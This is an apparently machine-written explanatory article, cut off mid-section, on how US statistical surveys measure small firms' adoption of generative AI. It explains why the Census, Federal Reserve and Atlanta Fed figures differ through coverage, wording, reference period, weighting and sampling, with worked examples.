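# How fast small firms take up generative AI, and what follows from the speed

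## Choosing what to count: small firms, adoption and speed

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a prompt. It reached a wide public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists, statistical agencies and central banks have since tried to measure how quickly businesses take it up. Small firms matter a good deal to this work because nearly all firms are small. Many of the tools also cost little and need no special equipment, so a small firm can sign up as quickly as a large one.

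Published estimates of AI use among US firms differ widely. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, used Census Bureau data to put the share of firms using AI at about 18 percent at the end of 2025. In the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), which surveyed firms with 1 to 499 employees between September and mid-November 2025, 46 percent said that they or their employees used AI. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) reports that firms of that size make up 99.7 percent of all US firms with paid employees, so the two figures describe nearly the same businesses within a few months of each other. Most of the gap must come from what the survey designers chose to count and which firms answered.

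Estimates of AI adoption also vary widely in the rest of the literature. Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, found rates from 5 to about 40 percent in surveys of firms. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, collected estimates for 2025 alone that range from 9 to 78 percent.

### Which firms are small

The SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that studies small business, defines a small business for research purposes as any independent business with fewer than 500 employees. By this definition, the United States had 36.2 million small businesses and about 21,000 large ones in 2022. This is the usual American definition, and it is broad enough to cover both a barber working alone and a manufacturer with 400 staff and its own IT department.

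The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) notes that the main European survey of firms leaves out those with fewer than 10 employees. A similar rule in the United States would exclude most firms, since about 57 percent have fewer than five employees. But when the St. Louis Fed economists applied the exclusion to Census data, they found no major effect on the adoption rate. AI use rises with firm size mainly among larger firms. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with less than 20 percent of firms with four or fewer.

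Non-employers are a bigger problem than the cut-off. These firms have no paid employees besides their owners, and they make up 29.8 million of the 36.2 million small businesses, or 82.3 percent. The Census Bureau's main source on AI use, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), covers only non-farm businesses with employees (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). The 46 percent figure also excludes non-employers, so both numbers describe fewer than one in five of the businesses that the government calls small.

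The rate of AI use among all small businesses depends mostly on non-employers, which the best-known surveys of firms leave out. Suppose that 18 percent of small employer firms use AI. The rate for all small businesses would then be about 11 percent if 10 percent of non-employers used it, and about 28 percent if 30 percent did. Both non-employer rates are hypothetical.

### Which technology, and whose use

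Many surveys ask about AI of any kind, including technology much older than chatbots. The examples in the BTOS question are machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which polls business executives, lists seven categories of AI, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. Allen reports its November 2025 results as 78 percent for any of the seven categories and 54 percent for large language models, the systems behind text chatbots. Both figures cover the same executives and month and use the same method of calculation, so the difference of 24 percentage points is due to the definition alone.

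The adoption rate for any AI should be an upper limit on the rate for generative AI, provided that respondents recognise the AI they use, but they may not. The Federal Reserve Banks told respondents that AI tools could include "features of software you already use" (*2026 Chartbook on Nonemployer Firms*, 2026). That wording may prompt an owner to count the text suggestions in an accounting package. If the question says only "AI", an owner who uses the same package may think of ChatGPT and answer no. Goldschlag lists this kind of embedded AI among the reasons surveys can underestimate use.

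Measured adoption also depends on whose use is counted. A firm can buy a system and build it into customer service, or an employee can paste a letter into a free chatbot without telling anyone. Survey questions about "the business" may capture only the first kind of use. The Census Bureau at first asked only about AI that a business used to produce what it sells. When the Bureau widened the question in November 2025 to cover every business function, the measured rate rose from about 10 to 17 percent. Even the wider question is about the business rather than its staff.

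A Census supplement to the BTOS, which ran from late 2025 into early 2026, measured AI use by firms and by their workers separately. Bonney and colleagues report that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms. Some firms had workers using AI although the firm had not adopted it, and some had adopted it although workers did not use it for their tasks. In a business of one or two people the distinction nearly disappears, since the owner is the management and most of the staff. The distinction grows with firm size, and so does the chance that the respondent does not know what colleagues are doing. About 10 or 11 percent of BTOS respondents answered "do not know" to the AI question in late 2025.

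About 41 percent of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, according to the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of individuals whose results Allen presents alongside the others. This is a share of workers, and converting it into a share of firms requires knowing how the users are spread across firms, since ten users could all work at one company or at ten different ones.

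### How recent, and how much

The core BTOS question covers the previous two weeks. The Census supplement also asks about the previous six months. The Annual Business Survey, a much larger and slower Census survey, asked in its 2023 round about the years 2020 to 2022. A longer period should catch more occasional users, but it also mixes old conditions with new ones. The 2023 round found an adoption rate of about 6 percent over a period that was nearly all before ChatGPT existed.

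Published summaries can make it unclear what period a figure covers. The SBA Office of Advocacy reports that 7.6 percent of businesses used AI between September 2024 and August 2025. That figure comes from the BTOS, in which each firm reports on a two-week period, so it is presumably an average of two-week readings. The share of firms that used AI at least once during the year would be higher.

In payment records, an ever-adopter is a firm that has paid for AI at least once, and a current user is one that pays for it in the period measured. If 30 firms in 100 have bought a subscription and 10 of them have cancelled, the ever-adopter rate is 30 percent and the current rate is 20 percent. Among a fixed group of firms, the number of ever-adopters cannot fall, so it can rise even in a year when more firms stop paying than start. Firms' plans measure use even less directly. Between December 2025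 and May 2026, BTOS readings of current use stayed between 17 and 20 percent, while 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months.

All of these are adoption rates, which count each firm or person as either an adopter or not. They don't measure depth of use, meaning how many functions, tasks and workers are involved, how often, and at what cost. Adoption can be widespread while use is shallow. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work, 35 percent had used it in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it every day that week. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, in *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, finds a similar pattern across work and private life, with nearly 90 percent of users using the tools every week but only a quarter every day. Among firms that had adopted AI, 57 percent used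 it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Census list.

### Counting firms or counting jobs

The last choice is how to weight firms, which can change a headline number as much as any change of wording. A firm-weighted rate counts every firm once, while an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers. The two rates differ in the United States because most firms are tiny but most jobs are in big ones. In the example below, the population shares come from Allen and the adoption rates are invented.

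| Employees | Share of firms (%) | Share of employment (%) | Invented adoption rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95 | 26.6 | 20 |
| 50–99 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 30 |
| 100–249 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 35 |
| 250 or more | 0.9 | 56.2 | 40 |

To get the firm-weighted rate, multiply each adoption rate by the share of firms and add up:

0.95 × 20 + 0.026 × 30 + 0.015 × 35 + 0.009 × 40 ≈ 21 percent

For the employment-weighted rate, use the shares of employment instead:

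0.266 × 20 + 0.076 × 30 + 0.097 × 35 + 0.562 × 40 ≈ 33 percent

Firms behave the same way in both lines. The largest firms contribute less than half a point to the first total and more than 22 points to the second. The higher figure means that a third of workers have an employer that uses AI somewhere, not that a third of workers or a third of businesses use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a gap of about the same size in real data, where the 18 percent of firms using AI in the Census supplement becomes 32 percent with employment weights.

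People cite the 78 percent from the Atlanta executives' survey as a share of US firms, as Goldschlag does, but Allen identifies it as employment-weighted. The Atlanta researchers also publish an equal-weighted rate of 69.4 percent, which counts each firm in the sample once. That isn't a share of all firms either, because 27.4 percent of their respondents had 250 or more employees, compared with 0.9 percent of actual firms. Applying the invented rates from the table to that sample gives an equal-weighted rate of about 30 percent, much closer to the employment-weighted 33 percent than to the true firm-weighted 21 percent.

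For small firms, the firm-weighted rate is usually the one to use, and it changes little with the size cut-off. Because 95 percent of firms have fewer than 50 employees, moving the cut-off in the example from 50 to 250 employees raises the firm-weighted rate only from 20 to 20.5 percent. The same move raises the employment-weighted rate from 20 to 25 percent.

### From a share to a speed

An adoption rate is the share of firms using a technology at one date. Diffusion is the spread of that technology among possible users over time, and a graph of the share using it often forms a stretched-out S. Few firms adopt at first, because the tool is unproven and hardly anyone nearby can show them how to use it. Each new user makes the next firm's decision a little easier, prices tend to fall, and the curve steepens. Growth slows again once most firms with a good use for the technology have adopted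 it.

The curve flattens at the ceiling, K, which is the share of firms that will ever adopt. It need not be 100 percent. A third of the small employer firms in the Federal Reserve Banks' survey had no plans to use AI, though plans change. Nobody can observe the ceiling while the curve is still climbing, so interpreting the current adoption rate requires a guess about it. If the ceiling is 40 percent, an adoption rate of 20 percent is halfway up, and on a symmetrical S-curve the yearly gains would start to shrink from there. But if the ceiling is 80 percent, 20 percent is a quarter of the way up and the fastest growth is still to come.

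Even with the dates and definitions settled, "fast" can refer to percentage growth or to the gain in percentage points. Firms' use of AI, under the older and narrower BTOS wording, grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, while workers' use of generative AI on the job grew by 31 percent in the year to November. In percentage points, however, firms gained 3.9 and workers 9.7. A low starting level inflates percentage growth, and a gain in points depends on where on the S-curve it falls, so comparisons between technologies need a measure such as the logistic slope, which takes account of both the level and the ceiling.

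Those comparisons usually set AI beside earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning ones that most industries use, that keep improving, and that prompt further inventions. Electricity and the computer are the standard cases. This breadth makes it harder to say when adoption happened. Allen notes that because generative AI tools are general-purpose, it is difficult to tell incidental use from more meaningful use. A firm that drafts one email with a chatbot and a firm that has rebuilt its billing around one can both count as adopters under a yes-or-no test.

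People draw two practical conclusions from the speed of adoption. One is that early adopters have only a brief first-mover window, the period when AI gives them an advantage their rivals don't yet have. The other is that slow uptake gives developers and regulators time to learn from failures in real use and correct them before most firms rely on the systems.

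## Reading the Census series across its changes of wording

The Census Bureau has asked employer firms about AI in the BTOS since September 2023 and publishes new figures every two weeks, which makes the survey an obvious source for measuring how fast firms adopt AI. But in three years the Bureau has used three wordings of its question and replaced the firms in the sample three times, so some of the movement in the published figures has little to do with what firms did.

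### How the survey works

Each year the Bureau draws about 1.2 million employer firms and splits them into six panels of roughly 200,000. It sends the questionnaire to a different panel every two weeks, so each firm receives it once every 12 weeks, four or five times before a new sample replaces the old one. Each two-week round of answers is called a wave. A large company has no better chance of selection than a small one, which suits a count of firms but yields few answers from large companies. By Allen's count, firms with 250 or more employees made up 2.2 percent of respondents in late 2025, or about 440 in a typical wave.

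The survey is voluntary, and most firms don't respond. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) puts the response rate for the winter of 2023–24 at about 16 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts it at around 10 percent two winters later, which works out at some 20,000 responses a wave.

The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes how the Bureau weights responses to adjust for the missing firms. If firms in Ohio with four or fewer employees reply less often than others, the ones that do reply count for more, and the Bureau makes a similar adjustment by industry. This corrects for differences between states, industries and three broad size bands, but it can't correct for differences in interest. Suppose, as an invented example, that firms using AI were one and a half times as likely to answer as otherwise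 similar firms. A published rate of 24.6 percent would then correspond to a true rate of about 18 percent. The bias could also run the other way. If it stayed the same from year to year, it would distort the level of the series but not its direction, though the fall in the response rate is a reason not to assume that it has.

The Bureau also leaves the 10 or 11 percent of respondents who answer "do not know" in the denominator. Dropping them would raise the late-2025 rate from 18 to about 20 percent, and if all of them were using AI, the rate would be nearly 29 percent. Bonney and colleagues kept them because some firms that were unsure whether they used AI expected to use it later, which suggests they may have been on the way to adopting it. Earlier studies based on the Annual Business Survey left such firms out, so their rates are not directly comparable with the BTOS figures.

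Then there is chance. For a wave of 20,000 answers with an adoption rate of 24.6 percent, the standard error is roughly

√(0.246 × 0.754 / 20,000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.645 gives a 90 percent margin of about half a percentage point. For the difference between two waves, the margin is about 0.7 points. These are minimum figures, because the formula assumes a simple random sample and the survey's weighting widens the true margin. The Bureau publishes its own standard errors, which are better for judging small changes.

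### Three wordings

In the first version of the question, the Census Bureau asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. Staff tested this wording in the summer of 2023 with cognitive tests, which check how respondents understand a question and arrive at an answer. Most understood it. The most common difficulty was deciding what qualified as AI, so the Bureau added a link to a definition. Some respondents worked in finance or accounting and knew little about their company's technical plans, but the tests indicated that they would choose "do not know" in that case.

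The Bureau chose this production wording to measure significant use, and Bonney and colleagues acknowledged that it might miss incidental and embedded use. A plumbing company that used a chatbot to write its emails could reasonably answer no, since it does not sell emails.

In 2025 the Census Bureau prepared a new AI supplement that went "beyond production", and it completed two rounds of cognitive tests on 20 June. From 17 November, the Bureau also broadened the core question to cover a business's use of AI "in any of its business functions", so a plumbing company that used AI only outside production could now answer yes. The examples of AI in the question stayed the same.

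Very little of the resulting jump, from about 10 percent to 17.3 percent, can reflect new adoption. The two readings are about two months apart because a federal government shutdown stopped collection, leaving three waves missing. The production series had been rising by 3.9 points a year, and at that pace it would have risen only about 0.6 of a point over the gap. Nearly all the rest must come from the change in wording, though the AI supplement, which began on the same day, may have contributed by affecting who responded.

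The most common way to misread the series is to join it across this change of wording. On a chart, the mistake appears as an unbroken line that jumps seven points in the autumn of 2025. It is harder to spot in text, where a writer might compare 10 percent in September 2025 with 24.6 percent in October 2026 and report a rise of nearly 15 points in about a year. Under the any-function wording alone, the rise was 7.3 points in 46 weeks, so about half of the 15 points came from the change of question.

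Multiplying the old figures by about 1.8, the ratio between the two national rates, would not reliably repair the break, because the ratio varies a lot between groups. Allen found that the new wording raised the rate by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. That makes sense if many manufacturers use AI in the office and few use it on the factory floor, while consultants do their production work in the office. A single multiplier would make manufacturers' past use look too low and consultants' too high. It is safer to leave the break visible. Poleg does this in *Firms using AI* by plotting the two wordings as separate series, and Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, mentions the new question alongside the jump.

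The third wording dates from 19 October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, noticed that the Bureau now asks whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI", followed by a note that the term was formerly artificial intelligence or AI. The Bureau attributes the change to Executive Order 14434. The question still covers any business function, so in principle it measures the same thing, but its examples have changed. The old list included machine learning and voice recognition, and the new one includes "generative SI for marketing, product design, or coding" and virtual agents for customer service. The unfamiliar name could make some owners answer no, while the more recognisable examples could make others answer yes, which would partly offset the effect of the name.

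### The national series

Under the production wording, the rate was 3.7 percent in September 2023 and 5.4 percent at the end of February 2024. Allen's growth figures imply four-wave averages of about 5.7 percent in September 2024 and 9.6 percent a year later. The last release under this wording came out on 20 November 2025, six weeks late because of the shutdown. The delay made its figure of 10 percent look more recent than it was. The Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, dated the figure to "near the end of 2025", but it came from September.

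Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every wave since then. The table below arranges its national figures in rows of six, so each full row covers all six panels once. The averages are simple means of the six waves.

| Waves (last day of the first and last two-week periods) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Nov 2025 – 25 Jan 2026 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 17.7 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 17.9 |
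| 8 Feb – 19 Apr 2026 | 17.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 18.9 |
| 3 May – 12 Jul 2026 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 20.8 |
| 26 Jul – 4 Oct 2026 (new sample) | 21.8 | 22.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| 18 Oct – 1 Nov 2026 ("SI" wording) | 24.2 | 25.0 | | | | | |

Kent Applied dates each wave by the last day of the two weeks that firms were reporting on. The U.S. Census Bureau's article of May 2026 uses the last day of collection, which is two weeks later. Kent Applied therefore lists the national rate of 19.8 percent under 19 April, while the Census Bureau article lists the same rate under 3 May.

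The rows show one sharp fall, from 18.9 percent in late January to 17.5 percent in early February. This drop of 1.4 points is about twice the margin for chance calculated above. Consecutive waves go to different panels, however, so the drop doesn't show that firms were giving up on AI. Each panel is surveyed again after six waves, and in the first three rows, each column follows one panel. The panel that gave 17.5 percent in February had given 17.3 percent in November, and every panel's rate rose each time it was surveyed again.

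The February wave was also the first without the AI supplement. In the previous six waves, the opening page mentioned that the survey included questions about AI. If this made AI users more likely to continue and others less likely, it would have raised the rates in the first row, and the one-point gain between the first two rows would understate real growth. The published figures are not enough to determine whether this happened.

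The same column-by-column comparison suggests that the newest wording, which introduced "Super Intelligence", made little difference. The rate fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent when the wording changed, but the two panels that have answered the new version had given 21.8 and 22.4 percent twelve weeks earlier. They therefore gained 2.4 and 2.6 points, close to the average gain of 2.5 points between the previous two rows. This evidence covers only two waves and can't rule out two opposite effects of similar size.

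Single waves are even less reliable for one industry than for the whole country because fewer businesses answer. In health care and social assistance, the rate went from 21.6 to 18.6 to 21.8 percent in three consecutive waves early in 2026. It is unlikely that one in seven of the sector's AI-using businesses stopped and then started again within a month. The next wave or two usually reverse a misleading result. A six-wave average avoids most of the problem because it includes every panel once, but it lags when the rate is climbing. In early October 2026, the six-wave average was 23.3 percent and the newest wave was 24.6 percent.

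### Differences by firm size

Willison used the Bureau's download to calculate six-wave averages for each of the seven size classes, up to the wave ending 4 October 2026. These are the last averages based entirely on the any-function wording.

| Employees | Firms using AI (%) |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3 |
| 5–9 | 21.1 |
| 10–19 | 22.1 |
| 20–49 | 23.8 |
| 50–99 | 27.9 |
| 100–249 | 33.5 |
| 250 or more | 40.7 |

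These figures form a J-shaped curve. The rate dips slightly after the smallest size class, then climbs steeply from about 50 employees upwards.

Part of the rise in reported use with firm size comes from the question itself. A firm counts as a user if any of its functions uses AI, and a large firm has more functions. Suppose every function in every firm independently had a 5 percent chance of using AI. A firm with three functions would then answer yes 14 percent of the time, and a firm with ten functions 40 percent of the time, even though AI would be equally common in the functions of both. Real functions aren't independent, and large firms have other advantages, such as IT staff. Still, the gap between 23 and 41 percent doesn't mean that a large firm uses AI nearly twice as much as a small one.

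The upturn in AI use among the smallest firms has a different explanation. Young firms tend to be active users of AI, and they also tend to be small. The Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) adds that generative AI may be worth more to a tiny firm than to one with a marketing department, because it lets the staff do marketing, web design or product descriptions that would otherwise require a specialist or a contractor.

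Under the production wording, firms with one to four employees had the second-highest rate of AI use of any size class in 2023–24, behind only those with 250 or more. Bonney and colleagues described this pattern as a U. The U became shallower when the wording changed. One plausible reason is that the production wording missed less AI use in very small firms, where producing a service differs little from running the business. Larger firms have whole departments that the wording left out.

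The Census Bureau's article of May 2026 reported that between December and early May, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but "didn't change significantly" among those with fewer. Over the same waves, the national rate rose from 17.2 to 19.8 percent. Firms with 50 or more employees are only 5 percent of all firms, so even a ten-point rise among them would have added just half a point to the national rate. Most of the increase must have come from firms with fewer than 50 employees, and the majority of all firms have fewer than five. The most likely explanation is that use among the smallest firms was rising, but too slowly for the survey to distinguish the rise from chance in each size class.

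The later figures support this. The rate for firms with one to four employees was still under 20 percent in May but averaged 23.3 percent over the six waves to early October. The other two size classes below 20 employees were both above 21 percent.

### The "decline" of 2025

In September 2025, a chart made from BTOS data circulated as evidence that companies were losing interest in AI. It came from *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, a post by Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. The chart showed six-wave averages of AI adoption rates by firm size, and the average for companies with more than 250 employees had fallen from a peak of nearly 14 percent to about 12 percent.

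Fortune (2025) asked on 9 September whether the dip was a blip or a bursting bubble, and pointed out that the share of firms expecting to use AI had not dipped similarly. The next day another Fortune article (2025) called it a "reversal" after a steep climb. That article also mistakenly gave 3.7 percent, the rate for firms of all sizes, as the rate for large firms in September 2023. The Bureau's trend line for the largest class started at 5.2 percent, so the error made the earlier climb look steeper than it was.

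Averaging six waves was sensible, but the sample of large firms was still small. With about 440 answers a wave, six waves contain around 2,600, and the 90 percent margin of error on an average of 13 percent is a little over one percentage point either way. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the fall, though probably not all of it. Measuring from the peak of a noisy series also tends to exaggerate the fall.

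A change of sample may also explain the fall in the average for large firms. The Bureau began a new yearly sample on 14 July 2025, the same month the average peaked, and answers from new firms replaced answers from old ones over the following weeks. If the new large firms happened to use AI somewhat less, the average would have fallen without any company giving up AI. This possibility is a reason to check the sample dates whenever the series seems to change direction in July or August.

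The old series ended a few weeks later, so it can't show whether the fall would have continued. The any-function series has risen, with large firms averaging around 30 percent early in 2026 and 40.7 percent in October. A real fall in use would have had to be very short, or limited to uses covered by the production wording, where the other uses counted under the new wording could hide it.

The SBA Office of Advocacy drew a more cheerful conclusion from the same survey that month in *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap*. It reported that AI use among firms with fewer than 250 employees had risen from 6.3 to 8.8 percent in six months. Large firms had been at 11.1 percent at the start of that period. The office concluded that small firms were about a year behind and catching up.

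That was a reasonable account of AI in production, but the gap looked much wider two months later, when the Bureau started counting every business function. With that change, the rate for large firms went from about 12 to about 30 percent, while the national rate, which mostly reflects small firms, went from about 10 to 18 percent. Large firms were evidently using a lot of AI in functions the old question didn't cover. The gap has grown in percentage points under the new wording, with large firms gaining about 11 points between early 2026 and October and firms as a whole gaining about five.

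Short trends had already misled people in the opposite direction. In its article of December 2024, the Census Bureau fitted straight lines to a year of data and calculated that, if the trends persisted, firms with one to four employees would need about 15 years to reach 25 percent. The arithmetic was correct, since their rate had been rising by 0.05 points every two weeks, or 1.3 points a year, and they had 19 points to go. On that path they would have been at about 7 percent a year later, with most other small firms lower still. Instead, the average for all firms with fewer than 250 employees was 8.8 percent by September 2025. A straight line fitted near the bottom of an S-curve will usually underestimate later growth. The 23.3 percent figure for October 2026 overstates the projection's error, however, because much of the difference comes from the change of wording.

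### What firms expected and what they did

The Bureau also asks firms whether they think they will be using AI during the next six months. Enough time has passed to compare several rounds of answers with what happened.

In the winter of 2023–24, about 6.6 percent of firms expected to be using AI by early autumn 2024, but the actual rate that September was about 5.7 percent. Firms' expectations were more accurate the following year. At the start of 2025, around 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and Allen found that the actual rate by the end of June was in line with that.

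In the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* put expected use at 22 percent. That figure comes from six survey waves, and the fairest test is to compare it with actual use 26 weeks after each one. The later waves end between 17 May and 26 July 2026 and average 21.1 percent, so firms were about one point short of their forecast after six months. The national rate passed 22 percent in the wave ending 9 August. In a summary of the same research, the Census economists said use would reach 22 percent in autumn 2026, and by then it was comfortably higher.

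Even the one-point shortfall may not be real. The question about future use covers six months, while the one about current use covers only two weeks and so catches fewer occasional users. Expected use should therefore be somewhat higher than later measured use, even if every firm predicts its own behaviour perfectly. The supplement may have widened the difference that winter. The questionnaire for the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) placed the question about the future after nine extra questions on AI, including the list of 15 business functions. Respondents who had just read that list may then have thought of uses they would otherwise have missed.

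A match between the totals also doesn't prove that firms carried out their plans. If four firms in every hundred planned to start using AI and didn't, while four others started without having planned to, the forecast would still match the actual total. Checking this requires following the same firms from one response to the next, which the rotating panels allow for up to a year.

The forecasts from spring 2026 were too low. None exceeded 23 percent, but by early October 24.6 percent of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks.

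## Reconciling surveys that disagree

The Census Bureau put AI use at 18 percent of firms at the end of 2025, and the Federal Reserve Banks put it at 46 percent of small employers a few weeks earlier. The figure from the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives was 78 percent. These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. A more useful approach is to list the ways two surveys differ and estimate how much of the gap each difference could explain.

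### How to compare two adoption rates

Six features of a survey affect the adoption rate it reports: the population it covers, how firms got into the sample, the question it asked, the reference period, who answered, and how the answers were weighted. The survey's date also matters when adoption is changing quickly.

It helps to start with the differences whose effect can be calculated. These usually include population and weights, since government statistics show how many firms there are of each size and how many people they employ. A regular survey such as the BTOS shows how much difference a gap of a few weeks or months between surveys would make.

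The effect of question wording is harder to estimate. The best evidence comes from a survey that included both versions of the question at about the same time. Without such a survey, an extreme assumption can still set a limit. For instance, if a fifth of respondents skipped a question about AI use, counting them all as non-users gives a lower limit on adoption among respondents.

The effect of sampling is best estimated last, as whatever the other differences don't explain, so the estimate also includes any errors in the earlier ones. Adding the estimates together would count some firms twice. For example, if one employee at a firm tried a chatbot two months ago, the Census Bureau might not count the firm, both because the use was an employee's and because it was too long ago, so the firm would appear in two of the estimates.

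### The BTOS and the Small Business Credit Survey

The 46 percent figure comes from the Small Business Credit Survey (SBCS), which the 12 Federal Reserve Banks run every year, mainly to study borrowing. It differs from the BTOS on all six points, though only slightly on some.

| | BTOS, end of 2025 | SBCS, September–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Non-farm employer firms of all sizes | Employer firms with 1–499 employees |
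| Sampling | Drawn by the Census Bureau; about 10 percent respond | Invitations through partner organisations and email lists |
| Question | Use by the business in any business function | Use for work by the business or any of its employees |
| Reference period | Previous two weeks | "Currently" |
| Respondent | Whoever answers for the business | Owners and financial decision-makers |
| Weights | Each firm counts once, adjusted by state, industry and size | Each firm counts once, adjusted by size, age, industry, location, and owner's race and gender |

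The surveys cover different sizes of firm, but this explains almost none of the 28-point gap. Firms with 500 or more employees are 0.3 percent of employer firms, so removing them from the BTOS would lower its rate by at most 0.3 points. Weighting doesn't explain much either, because both surveys count firms rather than jobs. Adjusting for the survey dates would widen the gap slightly. The SBCS closed on 14 November, just before the Census Bureau began using its any-function wording. If the BTOS rate had been rising as fast as it did over the following year, it would have been one or two points lower in early October.

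The reference period could matter more. An owner who uses a chatbot once a month might say that the business "currently" uses AI, but would often have to answer no if asked about the previous two weeks. Among workers in the Real-Time Population Survey, 40.7 percent used generative AI for their jobs and 35.2 percent had done so in the previous week. If firms followed the same pattern, a one-week reference period would reduce the SBCS rate from 46 to about 40 percent. The true effect is probably smaller, because the question covers two weeks and a firm with several users is less likely to go a week without using AI.

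The biggest measurable difference between the surveys is whose use they count. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2025 Small Business Credit Survey* (2025) asked whether the business, "or any of its employees", was using AI for work. In the Census supplement behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function and workers used it in 23 percent. The share with either kind of use is therefore between 23 percent, if every firm in the first group was also in the second, and 41 percent, if the groups didn't overlap. Counting employees' use would add at least 5 points to the BTOS rate and could add as many as 23. Some overlap is certain, so the true figure is well below the upper limit.

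The Federal Reserve Banks also told respondents to include AI features in software they already had, and counted quite slight use as adoption. Of the firms that used AI, 49 percent described themselves as experimenting with it, for example by testing tools, 44 percent had partially integrated it into their business, and 7 percent had fully integrated it. Without the experimenters, the adoption rate would be about 23 percent, only a few points above the BTOS rate. A BTOS respondent who had only tried a chatbot might well have said that the business didn't use AI in any of its functions.

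The Federal Reserve Banks asked firms that use AI how important it was to producing their core goods or services, and 21 percent answered "very important". Those firms make up just under 10 percent of all firms. That is almost exactly the BTOS rate under the old wording, which asked about AI use in producing goods or services. The match is suggestive but easy to overrate, because the answers allow several cut-offs and one of them was likely to fall near a Census figure.

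Differences in how much respondents know may explain a few more points of the gap. In the SBCS, 6 percent of respondents were unsure whether their firm used AI, compared with 10 or 11 percent in the BTOS. Owners probably know more about a small business than whoever answers a Census questionnaire, although in the smallest firms they are often the same person.

The SBCS also uses a convenience sample, made up of firms the organisers could reach rather than firms they picked at random. Partner organisations invite the businesses in their networks. One partner, the Women's Business Development Center, posted *The Federal Reserve’s 2025 Small Business Credit Survey*, an invitation to owners and key financial decision-makers. The Reserve Banks also wrote to earlier participants and to firms in commercial databases and on state lists of government suppliers.

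Firms reached this way are probably more inclined than other small firms to use AI. They read emails from business-support groups, bid for public contracts or appear in marketing databases, and they are willing to fill in an online questionnaire. The Reserve Banks correct the sample by raking, a method that adjusts the weights repeatedly until the mix of firms matches national statistics on each characteristic in turn. Raking can correct the share of restaurants or of firms in the rural South, but not the share of restaurants whose owners dislike computers.

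The sample for the AI question is also smaller than usually described. The survey received 6,525 responses from employer firms, but the AI questions were in an optional section at the end, and only 5,248 firms answered the one on adoption. If none of the other firms used AI, the adoption rate would fall from 46 to about 37 percent, before any change to the weights. This is a worst case, because people skip the end of a questionnaire for many reasons, such as fatigue after ten minutes of questions about loans.

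A true random sample of 5,248 answers would have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way at 90 percent confidence. That margin does not apply to a convenience sample, because collecting more answers does not remove bias. Sampling bias alone could explain the whole gap only if firms using AI were nearly four times as likely as other firms to end up in the sample. A smaller bias is more plausible. If firms using AI were twice as likely to be included, a true rate of 30 percent would appear as 46 percent.

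Question format can affect survey results, which makes the 2024 and 2025 rounds of the SBCS hard to compare. In 2024, respondents had to answer the AI question in their own words. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of those who answered were using AI or planning to. According to the San Francisco Fed report, more than 8,500 of 13,608 firms answered, so over a third skipped the question. In 2025, when respondents chose from a list of options, about 60 percent were using AI or planning to, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Small Business and AI* (2026). Both figures include non-employers. Some of the 20-point rise must be real, but the change in format makes it impossible to say how much.

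People often leave out these details when they quote the result. In *Welcome Remarks* (Cook, 2026), Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook told a symposium in June 2026 that nearly half of small employers were using AI, and that this contradicted the usual belief that AI favours big companies. The survey can't support that conclusion, because it has no firms with 500 or more employees for comparison. Among the firms it does cover, the San Francisco Fed found that those with 50 to 499 employees were the most likely to use AI, which points the other way.

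### Executives and workers

The 78 percent comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), a monthly online panel with about 1,000 responses. According to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the Atlanta Fed finds executives through public and commercial sources, phones them to confirm their position, and then invites them to join. About 70 percent of respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Respondents are not paid, which the researchers consider an advantage because paid online surveys of executives attract impostors.

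In November 2025, panel members reported which of the survey's seven categories of AI their businesses were currently using. The categories covered text generation with large language models, visual content creation, machine learning for processing data or images, robotics, autonomous vehicles, and any other AI.

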